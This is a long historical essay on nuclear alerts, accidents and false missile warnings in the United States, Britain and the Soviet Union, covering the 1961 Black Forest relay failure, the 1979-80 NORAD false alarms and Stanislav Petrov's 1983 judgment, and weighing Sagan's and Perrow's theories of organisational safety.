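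Britain's bombers were on an unrelated readiness exercise when the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2. Their commander, Air Marshal Cross, prolonged the exercise because of the crisis, and later raised readiness until Britain's nuclear forces could launch within 15 minutes. Neither Macmillan nor his defence minister had authorised this. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation thinks Soviet intelligence probably saw these steps as part of one plan for war. That is a guess, but outsiders would have had little reason to suspect the commanders were acting on their own.

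Even an alert that a president orders may not send the signal he intends. In October 1969 Richard Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces, hoping to make Moscow put pressure on North Vietnam. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri found that commanders fought or ignored some of his orders and carried out others more vigorously than necessary, where that suited their own organisations. Soviet analysts trying to infer Nixon's intentions from the alert would have seen activity that partly reflected the preferences of American commanders.

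### The Black Forest relay failure, November 1961

On 24 November 1961, during a long confrontation over Berlin, a fault on the American side cut the Strategic Air Command's contact with NORAD and the missile-warning radars. This looked like the start of an attack, and the command's leader, General Thomas Power, alerted his bases.

The Air Force had spent heavily to prevent this. Ray describes two routes from each of the two warning stations then working. From Thule, one ran by submarine cable to Newfoundland and then by microwave relay through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and Labrador and continued over commercial lines. It had been fully operational for only ten weeks. From Clear, one route followed the Alaska Highway through Canada, while the other used an undersea cable to Washington State and then telephone lines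 through California. All four ended at Colorado Springs, and the onward links to Omaha passed through a single relay station. (The third station, Fylingdales, did not start work until September 1963, so the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation is wrong to say it was cut off too.)

Accounts differ about what caused the failure. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation blames an overheated motor. *Disaster-Wise* (2014), a blog on technological accidents, blames a telephone technician's mistake at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs. *Threatening Coincidence*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, refers to a telephone company's switch. All three agree that one fault in Colorado was enough to cause the failure. *Disaster-Wise* also suggests that an earlier attack may have made the command more suspicious, since most analysts expected a Soviet first strike to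 begin with sabotage.

The command could react so strongly because its bombers were already on alert. According to its official history of alert operations (Strategic Air Command, 1991), half its bombers and tankers had been on ground alert since July, with the aim of taking off within 15 minutes. B-52 crews were therefore ready to start their engines when Power alerted his bases. But the alert also helped end the alarm, because a B-52 on airborne alert reached Thule by radio.

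A bomber near Thule later became one of three ways to check that the radar station had survived. The others were direct radio contact and a bomb alarm, a sensor that turned a light red at distant command posts if it detected a nuclear flash. During a power failure in the north-eastern United States in 1965, two bomb alarms wrongly showed red, and the government's emergency planning office went on full alert.

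On 21 January 1968 the B-52 flying near Thule, partly to rule out false alarms, caught fire. Katzenstein traces the fire to the cabin heater, which the co-pilot had turned up to its maximum. Most of the crew ejected, and the aircraft flew on over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles away. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation points out that, to officials in the United States, a nuclear explosion would have looked exactly like an attack on Thule, because the bomb alarm would have turned red and both radio links would have gone dead. Officials would hardly have suspected their own bomber, because the route map that the president had approved showed no flights near the base.

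### A Soviet alert order issued by mistake

A fault can also produce the alert order itself. In the mid-1970s a malfunction in the Soviet Union automatically generated an order to go on combat alert. It went to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Only one, in charge of a single division, obeyed. The others recognised the order as an error.

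Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, takes the story from a book by Valery Yarynich, a specialist in Soviet nuclear command, and does not count it as a true accident. The order would have raised the readiness of the missile force, but it was not the preliminary command, which enables the forces to receive a launch order.

The officers who refused this order received it during détente, when nothing in the news called for an alert, so their refusals don't show that people reliably catch a machine's mistakes. In a crisis, officers would have been expecting such an order, and more of them would probably have obeyed. American intelligence might then have seen the Soviet missile force go on alert for no reason it could identify. Commanders who are used to doubting their equipment may also doubt a genuine order.

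### Bombers without bombs

The Soviet Union avoided many accidents by not keeping its bombers on alert. A separate directorate of the defence ministry held the bombs in storage and would have brought them out in a crisis. As far as Podvig can establish, Soviet bombers took off with nuclear weapons only for nuclear tests. He knows of one bomber that landed with a weapon on board, after its crew abandoned a test.

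American bombers routinely flew with nuclear weapons until 1968. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs. Katzenstein writes that three safety mechanisms failed on one bomb and only a fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a nuclear explosion.

Soviet secrecy probably does not explain the absence of similar accidents with Soviet bombers, because it did not hide the navy's losses. Soviet submarines did carry nuclear weapons on patrol. They had frequent accidents, and three sank with 25 nuclear weapons. Secrecy could still account for part of the contrast, since Podvig found almost no documents on Soviet accidents and had to rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, although he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

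Unarmed Soviet bombers on the ground would have been easy targets for a surprise attack. Planners accepted this risk because they expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, which would leave time to load the weapons.

### Sagan's test of two theories

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these failures normal accidents. Adding a safety device may not help, because the device can also interact with other parts in unforeseen ways, as the bomber over Thule might have done.

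High-reliability theorists studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few serious failures. They attributed this record to backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a habit of learning from mistakes.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the military had strict discipline, plenty of money and many backups, and there had been no accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan therefore looked for near misses and examined what organisations did after them. Katzenstein reports that Sagan found strong evidence for both theories but sided with Perrow's, because the organisations actively resisted learning from their errors.

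The Goldsboro accident fits either theory. A backup switch worked, as high-reliability theory would predict. But three other safeguards had failed, and according to Katzenstein the same switch failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years.

The evidence on learning is mixed too. The Strategic Air Command left its bombers on a risky Arctic route in October 1962, two months after a navigation error had exposed the danger. But the Air Force fixed several causes of false alarms at Thule within months, and by the end of 1973 the Strategic Air Command had changed the procedures that demanded too many generals. Both faults made the system less useful for war. Organisations may be slower to admit mistakes that reflect badly on their own people, and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suspects that many accidents went unreported because units wanted to avoid blame. Podvig cannot tell whether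 Soviet institutions learned from their accidents, and he thinks secrecy made learning harder.

Sagan's findings undermine McGeorge Bundy's reassuring account of the missile crisis. Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that the risk of nuclear war had been small because both leaders were prudent and had "unchallenged final control." Sagan accepted that Kennedy may have been prudent but denied that he had such control.

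Defenders of the system can point out that no alert has ever ended in a nuclear detonation, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which stresses the danger, agrees in *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* that there have been no unintended nuclear explosions. This record does not show that the risk was low. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 incidents had carried a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 82 percent (0.99²⁰). A clean record is thus to be expected even at a level of risk that few people would accept, as it would be if the risk had been one in a million each time. The record only makes very high risks unlikely. If the risk had been 1 in 7 for each incident, a run of 20 without disaster would happen about once in twenty tries. Perrow's theory does not narrow the range, because it does not predict how often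 accidents should happen.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop deterrence theory, objected to worrying about accidents for a different reason. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote in a 1960 article carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine. "Decisions cause war." He granted that an accident could trigger a decision and concluded that governments should constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents. On this view, the engines starting at Kincheloe mattered only if they could have changed what somebody decided. That is a fair test, but alerts also affect decisions, because they allow less time to decide and leave some decisions to a pilot or a missile crew.

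### The case for alerts, and the race to re-alert

The main argument for alerts is that forces that can survive an attack have less reason to fire early. If a surprise attack could destroy the bombers on their runways, a president who received a doubtful warning would feel pressure to use them at once. The Strategic Air Command therefore increased the share of its bombers and tankers on ground alert from 11 percent in 1957 to half in 1961. It also split its B-52 wings of 45 aircraft into wings of 15 at separate bases, which gave Soviet planners more targets and let the bombers take off faster. In a history published as it prepared to disband, the command credited the alert force with helping to prevent nuclear war. The command was hardly a neutral judge, but the argument about survival does not depend on its opinion.

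The argument is weaker for missiles in silos, because being ready to fire protects them only if someone launches them before the attack arrives. According to the National Security Archive, 99.5 percent of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert during the October 1973 crisis.

Alerts can also work as signals. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the trimming of a tree in the demilitarised zone. The United States went to DEFCON 3 in Korea and sent B-52s and fighters, and the crisis was mostly over within three days. Jerome Martin, an Air Force historian, told *Smithsonian* magazine that the alert had worked as intended by improving readiness and showing resolve. A soldier who was there indicated to the magazine's writer that the crisis had come very close to an exchange of bombs and missiles. Soviet troops also stayed out of Egypt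 in 1973, but that does not prove that the alert that year kept them out.

Many critics would rather keep missiles off high alert. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush warned that high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch", as the National Security Archive notes. One proposal is to store warheads apart from their missiles and let the other side verify it. Podvig sees a danger in this in *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. If one country visibly made its missiles ready again during a crisis, the other might feel it had to do the same. Both would then rush to fit warheads, each treating the other's preparations as a warning, and this could be more dangerous than permanent alert.

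Podvig proposes taking missiles off alert in ways that the other side cannot detect. Neither country would then see the other re-arming, and neither would have to wait for an agreement on inspections. He argues that a missile without a warhead is safer even if nobody can verify that the warhead is gone, as critics would object. But re-arming would be hard to keep secret, because returning warheads to hundreds of silos would take convoys and guards that satellites might notice.

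An alert race also requires the second side to raise its alert level in response. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise, an American general in Germany saw signs of a Soviet alert and chose not to raise the alert level of his own forces.

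## False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

A false warning can set off an alert. Between October 1979 and June 1980, American officers took four reports of incoming missiles seriously enough to call in senior commanders. In three of those cases, aircraft or their crews began to move.

The procedure had three steps. Duty officers at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve centre in Maryland first compared their data in a missile display conference. If an attack seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officials, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first measures to protect the forces. The last step, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president. Nobody had ever convened one, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), which reported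 Senators Hart and Goldwater's investigation of the alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

### What the official counts include

Hart and Goldwater report that officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats.

The large numbers count routine conferences, not false alarms. These conferences dealt with heat sources that resembled rocket exhaust and with sensor changes that might produce odd readings. The 147 possible threats, about one every four days, are closer to a count of false alarms, but they could include real missiles that turned out to be heading elsewhere. The routine figures also leave out errors that began inside a computer or a communications link. NORAD's spokesmen thought such errors happened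 two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980. Anyone using these counts to calculate the odds of accidental war has to choose which events to include.

Only four alarms in these 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, though there had been other such conferences before. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described a seven-minute conference on 21 June 1978, which ended when NORAD found a computer error at one of its radars. That radar came near the end of the warning sequence, so an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start.

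### The rocket body off Oregon, 3 October 1979

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and put him into a threat assessment conference. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar, at Mount Hebo, had actually picked up part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

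In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski how chilling it was to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Under the rules, the duty officer should have started a further call, NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, Harold Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Neither Odom nor Hart and Goldwater mention any forces moving.

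Odom added that the White House switchboard could have connected Brzezinski and Carter instantly, but that they would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made". He offered the episode as background to a memo on the nuclear war plan. The episode supported his case against launch under attack, because the check that exposed the error used up most of the time available for a decision.

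### The test scenario of 9 November 1979

The next alarm was much more convincing because it came from software written to imitate a Soviet attack. NORAD was using the software to test its main computer system, the 427M, when the simulated data appeared on the live displays. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion and notes that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

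Screens at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed the same attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off, without Carter or Brown on board.

Brown sent Carter a detailed account, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. The warning satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. Brown wrote that the conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

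According to an Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, the transmission of the test data lasted three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. A National Security Archive headline states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but this is probably a mistake, since it contradicts both the Air Force page and Brown.

A more important disagreement concerns how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown is more likely to be right about the bombers. He had an obvious interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing within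 two weeks of the alarm and had access to the commands involved. Bomber crews certainly did go to their aircraft in June 1980, so later writers may have confused the two alarms.

The accident was avoidable. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had already recognised the risk of testing on the live system and asked for a separate computer, but its superiors refused for "lack of funds". Brown nevertheless judged the warning system fundamentally sound, and Brzezinski passed this on to Carter as a vindication.

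### Brezhnev's protest and the American reply

Five days before the November alarm, Iranian students had seized the American embassy in Tehran and taken its staff hostage. That crisis gave American officers no particular reason to expect a Soviet attack. Wright describes US-Soviet tension as low and thinks this made officers sceptical of the alarm from the start. The National Security Archive, however, describes relations as already difficult. They became much worse after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December.

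The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter on 14 November, after newspapers had reported the alarm. He called it "fraught with a tremendous danger" and added that there should be no errors in such matters. Press reports that nobody had informed the top American leaders at the time worried him most. Senator Hart asked NORAD about this too, and its officers told him they had thought almost from the outset that the warning was very probably false. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert before the press reported it.

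The Pentagon drafted a stiff reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, objected that Washington could not really blame Moscow for worrying. He wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence", and the complacency about them disturbed him. He found the draft gratuitously insulting, but Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, approved it by accident and did not want to reopen the matter.

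On 4 December a State Department official handed the reply to a Soviet diplomat. The reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered on 19 December that they had acted out of "profound and natural concern" and had not meant to start a polemic. American officials had another reason to play down the alarm, since NATO was debating new nuclear missiles in Europe and they feared that Moscow would use the incident to influence the allies.

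### Test data taken for real, in both countries

Moscow had not told Washington about similar errors of its own. On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited a warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To show him how the radar worked, the commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Podvig recounts that the training data showed a missile attack from China, and that the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The headquarters of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the Soviet system's operators used the path of an American missile for calibration, and the system processed it as real.

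Neither alarm triggered the Soviet procedure for retaliation. Podvig's account of both comes from a Russian history published in 2003, so the evidence for them is thinner than for the American alarms.

In his November report, Brown assured Carter that the same accident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, the computer of a new West Coast radar, not yet in service, treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, during a test of a warning satellite, a switch at a ground station in Australia was set to the wrong position.

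This time officers recognised the errors immediately, and no forces reacted. A general was monitoring each test, and before the second one NORAD had given the other command posts 72 hours' notice and opened a voice line to them. Test data still entered the live system, but because of these precautions people knew it came from a test.

### The Soviet launch of March 1980

The next alarm followed a real launch. In a training exercise, Soviet forces fired submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Hart and Goldwater count four missiles and date the launch to 15 March (the evening of 14 March in Washington). Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) mentions only two.

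Early in a missile's flight, a warning system can only estimate the range of places where the missile might land, called a threat fan. For one of these missiles, the fan covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. Two minutes later, the threat assessment conference began and the airborne command post started to roll. The conference ended after five minutes, when the data showed that the missiles had landed on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

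Odom thought the officers might have avoided the conference, but he considered it prudent based on what he heard on the line. There had been no malfunction, and Soviet launches from the Kurils were not unusual. This one looked threatening until the missiles had flown far enough to narrow the estimate of where they were headed.

### The failed chip of June 1980

A brief false warning on 28 May preceded the June alarms. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the reserve command centre's display showed 9,000. Nobody raised the alert level, but NORAD started a technical investigation.

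At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. The command's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.

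The Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's account for Carter, gives the rest of the sequence. Six minutes after the first warning, the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The last two checks would have been little help in November, when all the command posts received a coherent simulated attack and only the sensors contradicted it.

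The Pentagon's duty officer still raised the call to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that this was done to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. At Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, the national command post taxied into position but did not take off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and the Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute later.

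The fault was in equipment that NORAD used to send messages to the other command posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so its officers could not see what they were sending.

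This explanation is incomplete because random twos do not account for the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May. Brown also later wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June the error came back. A software change meant to catch it failed. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, the reserve centre's showed 2,020 and the Pentagon's showed six. Bomber crews again ran to their aircraft and started engines, although this was the error NORAD was trying to reproduce. The command's rules at the time required the duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of attack.

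The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference two minutes after the first display, and NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the data. The Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that the alarm never reached a threat assessment conference and that the airborne command post did not move. A later list by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, includes a threat assessment conference for 6 June, apparently by mistake.

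Officials disagreed about how serious the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, since people had judged the data correctly and bombers with their engines running were still many decisions away from an attack. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testified as head of the GAO that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are more convincing about the June alarms, because nobody at the command posts believed the data for long. But Scott Sagan objected, in the National Security Archive's summary, that a simultaneous Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation with Moscow could have made officials jumpier and led them to launch the bombers or do something worse.

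### Brzezinski's telephone call

The most famous story from these months is hard to match to any one of the alarms. Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, published it in his 1996 memoirs as Brzezinski had told it to him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and said that 250 Soviet missiles were on the way. Brzezinski told him to make sure that the Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was one minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

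Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests the call came in November 1979. The National Security Archive's 2012 account and IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) both accept that date. But Kimball (2019), in a passage almost identical to the one in the IPS paper, dates the call to 3 June 1980, as does Wright (2016) in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* The hour of the call fits June much better. The June alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls, whereas in November officers had doubts within a minute. The figures of 250 and 2,200 missiles match no known display from either alarm.

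Odom's notes add to the doubt. The National Security Archive quotes him as writing of the 3 June false alarm, "I monitored the call last night – eerie." That describes listening to a conference, not waking Brzezinski with a call to say that the country was under attack. Neither man mentioned such a call in the covering notes they attached to Brown's report in November.

The office notes are short, so the lack of any mention of a call is only weak evidence against Brzezinski's story. He was still telling it in 2011, when, according to Gizmodo, he told a biographer that had the attack been real, he wanted to be sure "we'd have company". He may well have received some call on 3 June. He may also have merged several memories, including Odom's account of being woken in October with four or five minutes left. The claim that he was one minute from calling the president depends entirely on his recollection.

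### Repairs

After the November alarm, NORAD got the separate test centre it had wanted. The $16 million centre reproduced the live computer system at another site in Colorado Springs, so programmers no longer had to test new software on the computers used to detect an attack. It began limited operation in September 1980.

In response to the June alarms, NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings to check its lines and instead sent ordinary test messages that contained no missile counts. Engineers added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender attaches a number calculated from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation to check that nothing changed on the way. A new display showed NORAD's officers what they were sending to the other command posts, and an alarm sounded if a message reported attacking missiles. Command posts also kept voice lines permanently open.

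The duty officer at the Strategic Air Command no longer had to alert the bombers at every sign of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. That comparison would have shown that both June alarms were false before the crews ran to their aircraft. Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the officers who decide whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it.

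The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) considered the November and June failures preventable, but not errors like those of October and March, because designers cannot plan for every object or flight path a sensor might pick up. The GAO attributed the wider problems to divided management and to a 1970 decision that made NORAD use standard military computers, which could not handle its work. By 1981 the 427M system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, and was five years behind schedule.

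The Pentagon promised to replace it by 1987, but by September 1985 the date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest. Bowsher also told Congress that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts still processed data differently, so the same sensor readings could produce different assessments. In June 1980 conflicting assessments had helped officers recognise a false alarm, but they would be a poor clue if a real attack could also produce them. He said NORAD had dealt with the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms, but "false events have not stopped".

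## The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. NATO's Able Archer exercise was still about six weeks away, but relations were already very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and the KGB had been looking for signs of an American nuclear attack since 1981. The officer in charge of the satellite warning centre, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported that the alarm was false. He later became known as the man who saved the world, but whether he prevented a war depends on what his superiors would have done if he had reported that the attack was real.

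### How sunlight imitated a missile

The report came from a satellite system called Oko, the Russian word for "eye", which the Soviet military had formally accepted for service only in December 1982. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Soviet radars could give leaders at most about 15 minutes of warning, and that satellites might extend this to 30.

A full set consisted of nine satellites, though Podvig counts only seven in operation that September. Each took 12 hours to complete a long, narrow orbit that came within 1,200 kilometres of the earth at one end and reached about 32,000 kilometres at the other. Once a day the high point was over northern Europe. From there, the American missile fields were close to the visible edge of the earth, so the satellite viewed them at a shallow angle.

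The angle was meant to prevent false alarms. A satellite looking straight down must distinguish rocket exhaust from sunlight reflected off clouds and the ground, but one looking across the edge of the earth sees a rising missile against black space. Sunlight reflected towards it must also pass through a long stretch of the lower atmosphere, where water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb certain infrared wavelengths. Forden and colleagues believe Oko's detectors had filters that passed only those wavelengths, around 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot exhaust shines strongly at these wavelengths, while the earth looks fairly dark.

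This design delayed detection, because the atmosphere also hid the missile at first. A satellite could not detect a missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 kilometres at 2.7 micrometres, or 30 to 40 kilometres at 4.3 micrometres. The designers accepted missing roughly the first minute of a missile's flight to reduce false alarms.

On 26 September, high cloud caused the satellite's viewing angle, which Forden and colleagues call a wise choice for suppressing sunlight, to greatly increase it instead. It was a few days after the equinox, and the satellite, Cosmos 1382, was just reaching the top of its orbit. A straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and on into space would have hit the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but with the sun, cloud and satellite lined up this way, a cloud could act as a mirror and send a much stronger beam towards the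 sensor. High clouds were also above much of the air that would otherwise have absorbed the light.

This explanation is a reconstruction from orbits and optics, and the high clouds over Malmstrom that day are an assumption. But it agrees with what is known of the Soviet inquiry. According to Podvig, investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, and RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. The following year, the Soviet Union also apparently began to keep a backup satellite over the Atlantic, above a fixed point on the equator. It viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle, so a reflection that dazzled one satellite would not dazzle the other.

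### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov, 44, was on a 12-hour shift at Serpukhov-15, the satellite command centre south of Moscow. A siren sounded and the word "LAUNCH" lit up in red on a wall panel. The computer rated the report's reliability as high. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) takes this scene from *The Dead Hand* by the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Petrov told Hoffman that he and his crew were in shock for 15 seconds. In the Sun Journal, Petrov describes shouting into an intercom to get people back to their seats.

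Four more reports followed, presumably as other clouds caught the light, and the computer changed its message from a launch to a missile attack. The crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. But the operators who examined a picture from the satellite's sensors could not see any launches. The ground radars showed nothing either, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* points out, but real missiles would not have come within their view for several more minutes.

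Less than five minutes after the alarm began, Petrov reported to the command post of the early-warning army that he judged it false. But he later told TIME that he had put the chances of a real attack at 50-50. He had to wait about another 23 minutes to learn that nothing had happened, according to Quartz's *Stanislav Petrov, who saved the world from nuclear war, is dead*.

The computer sent the alert automatically to the army's command post, and Podvig concludes that it went all the way up to the General Staff, which ran the Soviet armed forces. Petrov told Hoffman the same thing. He also described superiors calling him for more information, which they would hardly have done if they had known nothing of the alarm. These accounts contradict the version that Kimball repeats, in which Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow. He could still decide whether the human assessment that followed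 would support or contradict the alert.

The military treated the alarm as more serious than most and set up a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister. RFE/RL reports that Petrov's superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over his paperwork. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat so that the military would not have to admit it had rushed a flawed system into service.

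The public knew nothing about the alarm for about ten years. The evidence consists mainly of Petrov's interviews, a 1993 memoir by the retired general Yuri Votintsev, and semi-official Russian histories, one of which dates the alarm to July. The main events are well supported, but the evidence for what Petrov was thinking is his own account, given long afterwards.

### Petrov's reasons

The reason Petrov gave most often was the small number of missiles. He had been trained to expect an American attack to involve hundreds, enough to cripple the Soviet Union before it could respond. Launching five would achieve little except to provoke retaliation. He also thought a surprise attack unlikely. "Political relations with the United States couldn't have been any worse," he told the Sun Journal, but he thought only someone completely crazy would launch such an attack.

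His other reasons concerned the warning system, Oko. It was new, he knew it had flaws, and false alarms had happened before. The satellite picture did not confirm the computer's report. According to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the man who saved the world, dies at 77* (2017), he did not completely trust the system. He also told TIME that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war, which was a reason for caution but not evidence about whether the missiles were real.

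Some of these reasons would not have held in other circumstances. If war had already broken out in Europe, the satellite picture would still have shown no launches and Oko would have been just as new, but Petrov could no longer have thought an attack unlikely. The low launch count was reassuring only on the assumption that the United States would start a war with a much larger strike. If the fault had produced hundreds of false launches, as the American test software did in November 1979, the same assumption would have made the alarm more convincing.

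The assumption could also have been wrong. Soviet leaders feared a small, fast strike on Moscow. The following month the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, described the Pershing II missiles that NATO was about to deploy as a means for a "decapitation strike", one that kills a country's leaders before they can respond. But those missiles would have come from West Germany. A handful launched from Montana, half an hour away, made less sense as a surprise attack on the leadership.

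### What stood between the alarm and a launch

Petrov had no authority to order retaliatory strikes, although Salon's *The "man who saved the world" from nuclear annihilation has died* (2017) says he had only minutes to do so. The National Park Service, which preserves an American missile site that Petrov visited in 2007, more carefully credits his decision with preventing a mistaken retaliation. Petrov thought that if he had reported an attack, none of his superiors would have disagreed, and that any other officer on duty that night would have reported one.

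Podvig disputes that war would have followed. At least three more command centres would have assessed the warning: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the General Staff could start the procedure for retaliation. Its duty officer would first have had to contact the political leadership over a secure network and set up a conference call, which probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

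If the people on the call had believed the warning, they would first have issued the preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connected the channels that could carry such an order but did not itself order a launch, so Podvig thinks leaders might have issued it fairly readily. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, they could have chosen not to respond. Gennady Khromov, who had worked on Soviet strategic programmes for decades, told Podvig that leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

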